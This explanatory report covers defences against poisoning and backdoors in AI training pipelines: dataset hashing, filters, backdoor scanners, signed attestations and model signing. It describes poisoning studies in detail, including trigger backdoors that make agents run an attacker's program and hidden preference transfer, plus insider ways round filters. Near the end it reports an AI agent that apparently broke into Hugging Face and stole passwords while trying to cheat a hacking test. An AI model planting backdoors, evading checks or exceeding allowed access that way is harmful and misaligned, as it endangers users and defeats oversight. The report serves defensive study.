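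Software computes a perceptual hash from the broad visual pattern of an image, so a resized copy gets the same hash or a very similar one. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attacks, because attackers can craft an image that looks quite different to a model and still produces the expected hash. They relied on earlier work that fooled perceptual hashes and did not test that technique with their own attacks. A perceptual hash would probably stop the simple version of their attack, which put one picture behind 1,000 unrelated links. An attacker who knew about the check would have to craft each image separately, which is more work but something an intelligence service could easily do.

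For a company that can afford to train a large model, storing the images at the time of collection seems better. It takes disk space but loses no data. Academic groups download other people's lists because they can't afford to build their own, so they have to choose between checking exact hashes and keeping the full dataset.

### Adoption by 2026

Before the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub, both collections of faces, came with cryptographic hashes of their images. Neither had an official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found that only one of each six could check the hashes.

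After the researchers contacted the curators, six datasets added hashes: CC3M, the larger Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset for checking the hashes. But three more web datasets came out after the paper's first release, and none included hashes. LAION-400M's curators made the checks optional because, according to the researchers, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

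The option was still off by default in October 2026. The tool's page on the Python package index, PyPI's *img2dataset*, recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will reject some good images. The program computes a SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads, which helps a developer check later that the downloaded copy hasn't changed, but not whether it matches what the curator saw.

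LAION's hashes have two weaknesses. LAION computed them in early 2023, for links from web crawls that ran up to September 2022, so they record whatever was on those sites months or years after collection. If someone had bought a domain in the interval and replaced an image, the hash would match the attacker's version. LAION also describes the hashes as MD5, an older method, although Carlini and colleagues reported SHA-256. Researchers have long known how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so someone who owned a site from the start could prepare a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same hash, and swap them after LAION had recorded it. This wouldn't help someone who bought the domain later, because they would have to match a picture they didn't make, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to do that.

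Text datasets are easier to check when their curators publish the files themselves. In *File checksums*, a discussion on the hosting site Hugging Face, a user called jwkirchenbauer asked for file hashes like those already available for two text datasets, the Pile and RedPajama. A staff member replied that the site stores each large file under its SHA-256 hash, so users can already check their downloads. Checking the hash catches a damaged or intercepted download. It gives less protection if an attacker controls the site, because the file and its hash come from the same place.

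Governments have since endorsed most of these measures. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read it. The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), advises curators to attach a hash to every item of raw data and to download the items again periodically to check for changes. It advises developers to check the hashes during the download and discard any items that fail.

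After the download, the developer should sign the dataset and, where feasible, keep it in a signed database that only accepts additions. Anyone who revises the data for lasting use, for example by cropping or resizing an image, should add the new version as a separate entry, record the change, and sign it. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

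This is sound advice, and much stricter than the default settings of img2dataset. The agencies don't estimate how much data a developer would lose by discarding every mismatch, which may be why the practice hasn't spread. They also concede that hashing helps little with raw web crawls, because no curator reviewed an original version. For these crawls, they suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, and they advise organisations that cannot vet such data not to use it for now.

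### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed, and an unchanged file can still be harmful. LAION's hashes from early 2023 covered the links to abuse images, so a downloader that enforced them would have accepted those images as genuine. LAION found the images in 2024 only because child protection organisations supplied lists of hashes of known material. No such list exists for newly written poisoned samples, so developers have to examine the content to find them.

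The defences that Carlini and colleagues propose also assume that a dataset's maintainers are honest. A Merkle tree does not stop an insider who can edit both the data and the recorded hashes, because rebuilding the tree requires no secret. A dishonest maintainer could also give one customer a different list from the one everyone else receives.

Publishing the root makes both much harder. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log, like the one for website certificates, so that anyone can check what they received against it. Dahme's options for where to put the root include a public log, a blockchain and git, which programmers use to record changes to code. Git is a weak choice on its own because an administrator can rewrite its history, so it helps only if outsiders keep copies. A company with a private dataset can publish the root too, because 32 bytes reveal practically nothing about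 the data, or it can leave the root with an auditor. An insider who later alters the data would then have to change the auditor's copy as well. A state-level attacker might manage that, but would have to break into a second organisation.

The root must also reach the auditor before the tampering happens. An insider who knows the company will send it on Friday can add poisoned samples on Thursday, or weaken a filter months earlier. The auditor will then receive a root that matches the poisoned dataset, as also happens when the crawler collects poison from the open web.

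## Can poisoned samples be found and removed?

Hashing cannot reveal poison that was in a dataset from the start, but developers can look for it with some of the filters they already use to improve data quality.

### What filters look for

The filters that take the least compute apply fixed rules. They drop pages from blocked addresses, very short pages, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages in the wrong language. De-duplication removes copies, which makes posting the same text in many places less useful to an attacker. A small trained classifier then scores the remaining pages for quality.

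In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much poison gets past filters like these. They copied pages from a public web crawl, replaced readers' comments in the copies with poisoned text averaging about 37 words, and ran the pages through filters from Dolma 3, a large open training dataset. The fixed rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language checks kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, so about 5.5% survived. De-duplication made no difference, presumably because each comment was on an otherwise unique page.

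The quality filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages with their original comments, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates. The filters reduce the amount of poison without detecting it, because they discard most of the web whether or not it contains poison.

Other methods examine how a model represents each sample internally. When a model reads a text, it converts it into a long list of numbers, and texts that the model treats as similar get similar lists. A method from 2018 called spectral signatures finds the direction, v, along which the lists vary most, and scores each sample by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

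score = ((sample's list − average list) · v)²

The developer removes the samples with the highest scores. If a few hundred samples share a strong trigger, they may pull v, the main direction of variation, towards themselves and stand out. Activation clustering, also from 2018, groups the samples within each label and treats an unusually small group as suspicious. Researchers developed both methods for classifiers, where every sample has a label such as "truck". Web text has no such labels and varies in many harmless ways, so v is more likely to separate code from prose than poison from clean text.

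A developer can also ask a second language model to read every sample and flag anything suspicious. If the second model has a hundredth as many weights as the main model, reading the whole dataset takes about a three-hundredth of the computation used for training. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), while reading takes about two. However, a model that small may miss subtle poison.

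Data attribution starts from a model's bad behaviour and traces it back to the samples that caused it. In the simple training rule, a step on sample z changes the weights by −η × gradient(z). If b is an example of the bad behaviour, the step changes the model's error on b by approximately

−η × gradient(b) · gradient(z)

The dot product is large and positive when the two gradients point the same way, which means training on z made the behaviour more likely. The developer ranks the samples by this number and inspects the top of the list. The calculation is hard for billions of samples, especially as the weights change throughout training. It also requires an example of the behaviour, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger may never see. Banerjee and Aarne still consider this targeted search more tractable than general filtering, because there may be only a few catastrophic behaviours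 to search for.

### How few samples are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker must poison more documents as the training dataset grows. Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which implied that attackers would need more documents and made large models seem safer. In a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data for each setup and repeated every run three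 times, which made 72 models.

The attack aimed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 13-billion-weight model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens.

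Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. It also held when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed how many poisoned samples the attack needed.

These results are strong evidence that adding clean data doesn't dilute a simple backdoor, but they don't show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial model. The researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so it never had to pass a filter. A filter that looks for unnatural text would have a good chance of catching random gibberish. Making a model produce gibberish is also much simpler than making it insert a subtle security flaw into a particular customer's code.

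### The arithmetic of a very good filter

Banerjee and Aarne use the figure of 250 to show how accurate a filter would have to be. If a filter catches a fixed share of poisoned documents, the attacker can compensate by placing more of them:

documents to place = documents needed ÷ (1 − share caught)

If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to place 250,000 for 250 to get through. At the 1,150 tokens per document that Banerjee and Aarne assume, that comes to 287.5 million tokens, or about 0.0003% of the training data for their hypothetical model, which has 5 trillion weights and is trained on 100 trillion tokens. With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker would need only 25,000 documents. Souly and colleagues report a longer average of 1,680 tokens, which would raise the share for the 99.9% filter only to about 0.0004%.

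Poisoning even a small share of a dataset can take an attacker a lot of work. Graf and colleagues estimate that a poisoned comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, after allowing for pages without comment sections and comments that the text extraction misses. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Automated commenting tools can do this, though website moderators might notice.

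The calculation assumes that the filter misses each document independently, but documents written for the same attack resemble each other, so a filter that misses one will probably miss many. An attacker who finds a style that always passes needs only 250 documents, however good the filter is on average. The resemblance can also help the defender. If 250,000 documents contain the same odd phrase, an engineer who finds one can search for the rest.

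The calculation also assumes that the number of poisoned samples needed stays at 250 for a model hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with gibberish and language switching, a model's sensitivity to poison depended on both its size and how far its training had progressed. The number needed may therefore be only approximately constant, and only over a limited range.

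Finally, Banerjee and Aarne assume that the filter never removes clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 100 trillion tokens, it would discard a trillion clean tokens, or about 870 million documents of the assumed length. For each poisoned document it caught, it would throw away about 3,500 clean ones. They warn that such losses would make the model less capable. Losing a random 1% would probably do little harm, since developers already discard so much web text, but a poison filter's mistakes wouldn't be random. A filter for malicious code, for example, might remove many of the articles that teach a model how to prevent attacks. People also couldn't review 870 million flagged documents, so the developer might never learn that an attack had taken place.

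### Survival through later training

Fine-tuning can remove poison introduced during pre-training, but experiments have produced different results on how often it does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model with 6.9 billion weights to answer German questions in English, and its language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. However, this training directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't be sure of choosing the right correction.

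Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

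The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

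The attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents, though. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents in this experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the number of documents an attacker needs depends heavily on the behaviour they want to implant. Because all three models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether the number or the share matters for this kind of backdoor.

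Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. Graf's group trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on poison that favoured one company over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning rarely includes the trigger, so nothing corrects the model's response to it, whereas a general preference can affect many answers. Neither group tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

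Some developers also have another model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted. Rewriting is meant to preserve a text's meaning, so it also preserves poison that works through that meaning.

### Poison that looks harmless

The filters discussed so far can work because the poisoned text contains something odd or objectionable. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, can pass on a trait through text with no such content. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes unrelated data, such as strings of numbers that a human reviewer would have no reason to object to. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers also becomes fond of owls.

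The effect generally requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that it nearly vanished when a Qwen model trained on data written by GPT-4o. This requirement rules out most outsiders, but it offers less protection inside a company that trains new models on the output of related ones. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to record which model wrote each synthetic sample. Forethought suggests extra caution with data generated partway through a training run, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor the data to it.

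Draganov and colleagues then produced an attack without this limit. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They removed every answer in which keyword searches or a language-model judge found a reference to the target or any sign of favouring it. The remaining answers, such as a correct conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit, looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. But GPT-4.1 still picked up the preferences when trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3, an unrelated model. Asked 50 versions of "name your favourite" person, country or religion, it chose Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the United Kingdom 50% and Stalin 33%. Models trained on clean answers almost never chose these targets.

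Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived eleven defences, including a control that deleted a tenth of the samples at random. The strongest judge was given the target, the method and the model that had written the data. It flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned samples, and GPT-4.1 trained on the rest still chose Reagan 64% of the time. A judge without that information caught at most 1.2%, even though it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Spectral signatures made almost no difference. A classifier trained on actual examples of the poison stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

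Two details make the result less alarming. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned samples, so methods that look for an unusual minority had no clean majority to compare it with. The researchers are also too dismissive of paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites every answer. They call the reductions marginal, but for GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing at least halved the attack's success rate for three of the four targets. The rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. For the fourth target, the United Kingdom, it rose from 36% to 52%.

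The attack also depends on the share of poisoned data, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned. An outsider who slips a few hundred samples into a large collection would therefore probably achieve little, but a company that sells fine-tuning data, or an employee who prepares it, could control a large enough share. Model size is less of a concern here than in most such experiments, because GPT-4.1 is a commercial model and the attack generally grew stronger with size across three versions of Gemma 3. Even so, the same Reagan data succeeded 96% of the time on one newer model and 6% on another.

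In an inductive backdoor, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, the model works out both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from its training data. Neither has to appear in the data, and when the trigger doesn't, searching for known triggers is useless. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors, subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer. That may be too pessimistic for inductive backdoors. Draganov and colleagues tested their well-informed judge on two datasets from Betley and colleagues' work, one that gives a model the persona of Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. The judge caught every poisoned sample in both and wrongly flagged almost no clean ones, but it had a description of each attack, and a real defender would have to guess what to look for. Counting unusual words caught all the poisoned samples in the first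 dataset and none in the second.

### Scanning the finished model

A developer who can't find poison in the data can look for its effects in the model. This also covers backdoors that didn't come through the dataset, including those in a swapped model. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that checks models for three signs of a backdoor.

One sign of a backdoor is that the words of the trigger attract the model's attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. The trigger also makes the output much less varied. For example, it might produce the same insult every time, whereas a request for a poem can have thousands of reasonable answers.

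Backdoored models also tend to memorise the poisoned samples they were trained on. When Microsoft's researchers prompted such models with the markers that normally structure a chat, the models often repeated pieces of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger. Finally, triggers tend to be imprecise, so part of the phrase may be enough to set off the behaviour. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, scores them against the three signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It doesn't require training the model further or knowing what the backdoor does.

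Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and deliberately backdoored versions of open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In its announcement, Microsoft describes the false-positive rate as low but doesn't give the rate or the share of backdoors caught, so a developer cannot tell from the announcement how reliable a clean result is. The scanner needs access to the weights, which a laboratory has for its own models but a customer often doesn't. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct.

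That is a serious gap because a skilled attacker would probably want varied output. The scanner should handle the fixed command in Hu and colleagues' experiment fairly well. It might not handle the random gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment, which makes the output less predictable rather than more. A preference planted by Phantom Transfer has no trigger phrase to reconstruct unless the attacker adds one.

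Triggers may also become more precise as training continues. Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling their trigger sometimes set off the backdoor just after poisoning. Further training on clean text quickly reduced these false activations but weakened the backdoor itself only slowly. A scanner that relies on finding phrases similar to the trigger might therefore work less well against poison from early in pre-training than against a backdoor recently added by fine-tuning.

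Questioning the model is a simpler check. Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite things and had another model judge the answers. The judge flagged a problem in every test of a model with the ordinary pro-Reagan poison, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with either kind of poison.

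### Attacks on the filter itself

An outside attacker has to guess how a company's private filters work and can test poisoned samples only on public filters, such as those Graf and colleagues used. If the finished model has no working backdoor, the attacker can't tell which stage removed the poison.

An insider who can run the filter can learn within seconds whether a document passes. They can write many candidate documents on their own machine, keep the 250 that pass and place only those. They no longer need to place 250,000 documents, which someone might have noticed. Forethought recommends testing for this by having a team of mock attackers try repeatedly to beat a fixed set of defences. If the attackers usually succeed, the company has good reason to keep the details of its filters secret from most staff.

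Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing that knowledge, so that one team works on spam, for example, and another on hidden messages. An insider on either team would see only part of the filtering that poisoned samples must get past. They admit that this slows work, may produce worse filters and gives great power to the few people who understand the whole system. It would also do little against an intelligence service that had broken into both teams' computers.

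An insider could also weaken the filter. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne propose planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. If the filter normally catches 99.9% of such samples and a developer plants 10,000, about 10 should get through. If 100 do, the catch rate has fallen to 99%, and someone should find out why before training starts. The test can reveal damage that checking the filter against its recorded hash would miss, such as damage from poisoned examples in the filter's own training data. The developer must remove any planted samples that get through, or they will poison the model.

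A careful insider would leave the filter's general performance alone and add a narrow exception for documents containing one unusual phrase. The filter would still catch the planted test samples, because none of them contains the phrase. If the filter is a list of rules, someone reading the code might notice the exception, which is a reason to require a second person's approval for changes. If the filter is a trained classifier, the exception would itself be a backdoor, as hard to find as one in the main model. The people who plant the test samples should at least be separate from those who run the filter, and should change the samples regularly, since an insider who knows them could make the filter catch those and little else.

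Even a perfect filter can only remove poisoned samples from the data it checks. An insider who can write to the dataset after filtering, or point the training program at a different folder, can bypass it.

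## Can signed records show where a model's weights came from?

Developers can use attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was made, to make a filter harder to bypass. Each stage of the pipeline signs a record of the files it used and produced, and the next stage accepts only files with such a record.

### A chain through one fine-tuning run

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer questions about tax law. A filtering program reads the raw conversations, removes the bad ones and writes the training dataset. It then hashes its inputs and its output and signs a record that links them. Before training starts, the training program hashes the dataset it was given and looks for a signed filtering record with the same output hash. If there isn't one, it stops. Otherwise it trains the model and signs a record of its own, and a testing program later does the same. The company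 ends up with three records:

filtering: raw data + filter code → dataset

training: dataset + base weights + training code → new weights

testing: new weights + test questions → pass

A release gate is a program that checks these records before anyone can deploy the model. It hashes the weights proposed for release, finds the testing and training records for that hash, and uses the dataset's hash to find the filtering record. If a record is missing or two hashes don't match, it blocks the release.

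An insider who adds 250 poisoned samples after filtering changes the dataset's hash, so training doesn't start. If they replace the finished weights, the gate finds no training record for the replacement. But poison already in the raw data gets through, because every record about it is true. The chain also has to start somewhere, with unsigned pages from a web crawl and perhaps with base weights from another company that published no record of how it made them.

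### The tools

Most of the tools for this come from ordinary software security. In-toto is a framework for writing and checking signed records of each step in building software. It also lets a project's owner set out in advance which steps must happen and who may sign for each one. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how trustworthy a record of a software build is. It ranks a record made on an engineer's own laptop below one from a separate build service that the engineer can't alter.

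Sigstore lets people sign files without guarding a secret key for years. They log in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a short-lived key. It also records each signing in a public log that accepts only additions. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first full version of a tool for signing AI models this way.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still be valid. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of all the files' hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published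 it in June 2025, and its developers were still planning to add details such as the sources of the training data. A basic OMS signature therefore identifies the publisher and the files but doesn't record how the publisher made them.

An AI bill of materials fills that gap by listing everything that went into a model, such as datasets, base models and software libraries. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now have fields for AI. An unsigned list is no more reliable than the descriptions that developers write by hand on model-hosting sites.

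### What to record

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes six kinds of claim that a developer should sign for each training run. The right-hand column gives an example of a change that each kind of claim could reveal.

| Subject | What the developer records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Names, versions and hashes of datasets, and how the run samples from them | Someone gives one source ten times its approved share |
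| Code | Training scripts, configuration and their exact version | Someone edits the code that computes the gradient |
| Environment | Versions of software libraries and the hash of the system image | Someone installs an altered library |
| Hyperparameters | Optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds | Someone raises the learning rate for part of the run |
| Compute | Type of chip and versions of its drivers | Someone moves the run to unapproved machines |
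| Run | Start and end times, and hashes of the logs and output files | Someone edits the log afterwards |

The hyperparameters and compute details go into the record as hashes, so a company can keep them private and still prove them to an auditor later. A second list covers the release, including the results of security scans and tests, the permissions the model needs, and whether any of its files contain program code.

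Tan and colleagues' gate can allow, block or quarantine a file. In their example, a team downloads another organisation's checkpoint for fine-tuning. The checkpoint has no signature, and its file format can run code when opened. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, and a person decides what to do next. This seems sensible while so few files come with signed records, but a team that has to quarantine most of its downloads may start approving exceptions without much thought. Tan and colleagues plan to count such exceptions, but they have not yet published any results. They acknowledge that the gate can't reliably detect subtle backdoors.

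### A working system with one key

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training service that writes the records itself. A user uploads a dataset, a model and some settings, and the service trains the model in a locked-down environment. It then hashes all the inputs and outputs, signs an in-toto record and produces a signed bill of materials. This added about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. However, the models were small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card, and hashing a large model would take longer.

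The service is trustworthy only because it doesn't let users run their own code, which they might use to falsify the records. This restriction would be a serious problem for an AI laboratory, whose researchers constantly write new training code. The prototype also supports only certain simple tasks in one software framework.

It also signs everything with one key that the service holds. Anyone who stole the key could write a complete false history for any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest giving each organisation its own key and keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. That prevents an intruder from copying the key, but one who controls the service could still have the device sign false records.

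*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, argues that to hide their involvement, attackers must compromise several parties, such as the system that makes the model and the one that manages the keys. In the AIBoMGen prototype, the same platform makes the model and manages the keys.

### Valid signatures on the wrong evidence

A gate that checks only signatures misses many problems. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, tested three gates against nine kinds of manipulation and error. A gate that trusted the pipeline's own planning software blocked one. A gate that only verified signatures blocked three, but accepted a fairness test of an old dataset and a robustness test that the model's own developers had signed. The strictest gate blocked eight. It checked who was allowed to sign each record, when they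 had signed it, and which files and intended use the record covered.

All three gates missed the ninth. Someone had changed how a fairness test defined its groups, but nobody had listed that definition among the test's inputs, so the old result still looked current.

To find out how common such gaps are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that reruns a stage only when one of its listed inputs changes. They replayed 38,083 saved changes. In 3.3% of them, DVC's rule would have reused an out-of-date result, and 31% of the projects had this problem at least once. The researchers inspected 40 cases by hand and confirmed an unlisted input in 36. In 14, the change had plausibly altered the result.

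One of the projects estimates home values for property assessments in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its developers corrected a line in the script that measures whether the valuations are fair. They hadn't listed the script as an input, so DVC would have kept the old measurements. They fixed this in August, and the replay found no further cases.

These were honest mistakes in public projects, most of them small, so the rates may not apply to AI laboratories. But a patient insider could exploit the same gap by putting a malicious change in a helper file that nobody has listed as an input, and every signature would remain valid. The remedy is to automatically add all the code that each stage imports to its list of inputs. When the researchers did this, the share of changes with out-of-date results fell to 0.4%, and the share of stages that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%.

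### Checking the weights in use

The main defence against a model swap is to sign the weights when training ends and compare their hash with the approved one just before loading them. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that if a company signs only at publication, an insider can tamper with the model beforehand and the signature will cover the altered version. It recommends signing both when training ends and at publication.

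Hashing large files takes time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model from 2019 with 1.6 billion weights. At that speed, hashing a model with a trillion two-byte weights would take about an hour and 40 minutes. Companies can shorten this by hashing many files at once.

Gan and Ghodsi's program, Sentry, does the hashing on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Using the SHA-3 hashing method, it was up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor. With the more common SHA-256, it was at most about 30 times as fast on the same machine, because ordinary processors have special instructions for that method. Either speedup makes it more practical to check a model every time it loads. Gan and Ghodsi argue for such regular checks to guard against insiders, and cite an intern who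 sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

Sentry checks the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, so nobody can swap the file between checking and loading. It relies on the machine doing the check being secure, because someone who controls that machine could disable the check or alter the weights afterwards. The approved hash should also come from a system that the people running the servers can't edit, and the company should approve the system prompt in the same way.

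Companies often compress weights by storing each number less precisely before serving the model, which changes the hash. The conversion therefore needs its own signed record, with the original weights as its input. Because conversion takes far less computation than training, a second team can often repeat it and compare the results. A customer who uses the model over the internet never receives the weights, so can't make these comparisons.

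Swaps are harder to detect during training because the weights change at every step, so nobody knows in advance what their hash should be. A developer can still have the training program sign each checkpoint and refuse to restart from an unsigned one. This stops an attacker who edits a saved file between a crash and the restart. Sentry can sign a checkpoint while it is still in the GPU's memory, which also protects it as the program saves it.

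But if the attacker changes the weights in memory at step 40,300, the program will include the change in the checkpoint at step 41,000 and sign it. The signature shows which program saved the checkpoint, but not whether the preceding thousand steps followed the approved code. Fine-tuning is a partial exception when developers freeze most of a model's layers and train only the rest. Sentry can hash each layer separately, so an auditor can confirm that the frozen ones haven't changed.

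### Records for synthetic and bought-in data

A developer who mixes data from many sources needs to know where each sample came from. For synthetic text, the record should include the prompt, the settings and the hash of the model that wrote it. For purchased data, it should include the supplier's name and signature. If a supplier later turns out to have sold poisoned data, the developer can find every affected sample and every model trained on it. The records also show which samples came from a related model and so might pass on one of its traits through subliminal learning.

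Sentry attaches a hash and a supplier number to every sample. Training programs shuffle their data, so one batch may contain samples from a dozen suppliers. Sentry therefore keeps a running total of the hashes for each supplier:

total = h(sample 1) + h(sample 2) + … (mod q)

Here h is a hash function, and "mod q" keeps the total to a fixed length. The total doesn't depend on the order of addition, so it should match the supplier's signed total however the program shuffled the samples. In Gan and Ghodsi's tests, increasing the number of suppliers from one to 128 made the checking only about 15% slower.

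The comparison comes after the program has processed the whole dataset, so a developer who runs it alongside training will discover a substituted sample only after the model has learned from it, and will have to return to an earlier checkpoint. For images, Gan and Ghodsi's hash covers the pixels, so the developer should also include the label and supplier number in the hash.

Suppliers can also lie about their sources. A company that promises conversations written by people may sell text generated by a cheap model, and the buyer has no reliable way to tell. Even an honest supplier can't provide the hash of a model's weights if it used another company's model over the internet. The signature still gives the buyer evidence of what the supplier promised.

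### Who signs models in 2026?

NVIDIA is the clearest public example of a company that signs its models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format and has an interest in promoting it, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. Laboratories that serve their best models only from their own machines have less reason to publish signatures, because customers have no weights to check. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those laboratories sign weights internally.

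A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why signatures from a model's publisher matter. An AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made the site's processing system run its code, then stole passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to a later account from Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had been testing the agent's hacking skills, and the agent was apparently trying to cheat on the test.

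Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets but "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (small applications that users host on the site). The company had also checked its software packages and system images and found them clean. It was still assessing whether the agent had reached customers' or partners' data.

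The agent's apparent motive makes this finding more plausible, since altering other people's models wouldn't have helped it cheat. But users had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation of its own systems. If a model's publisher had signed it with a key kept off those systems, a user could have checked the download independently. The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hosting site altering a model, but that is true only if users check the signature and know whose it should be. Otherwise, the attacker can sign the altered model under another name.

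### False records and public logs

A record can be false even if its signature is valid, just as the tampered xz releases carried valid signatures. An insider who controls the training program could train a model on poisoned data, then sign a record that names the approved dataset as the input. The release gate would find nothing wrong, because the approved dataset exists and has a valid filtering record, the hash of the weights is correct, and nothing in the weights shows which dataset produced them. Someone would have to verify the training itself to detect the false record.

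Using a separate key for each stage limits the damage if one is stolen. Someone with only the testing key can't forge a training record. The training key is the most valuable, because its holder can sign a record claiming that any weights came from any dataset. Laboratories should therefore give it to a tightly controlled system rather than to the engineers who run training jobs.

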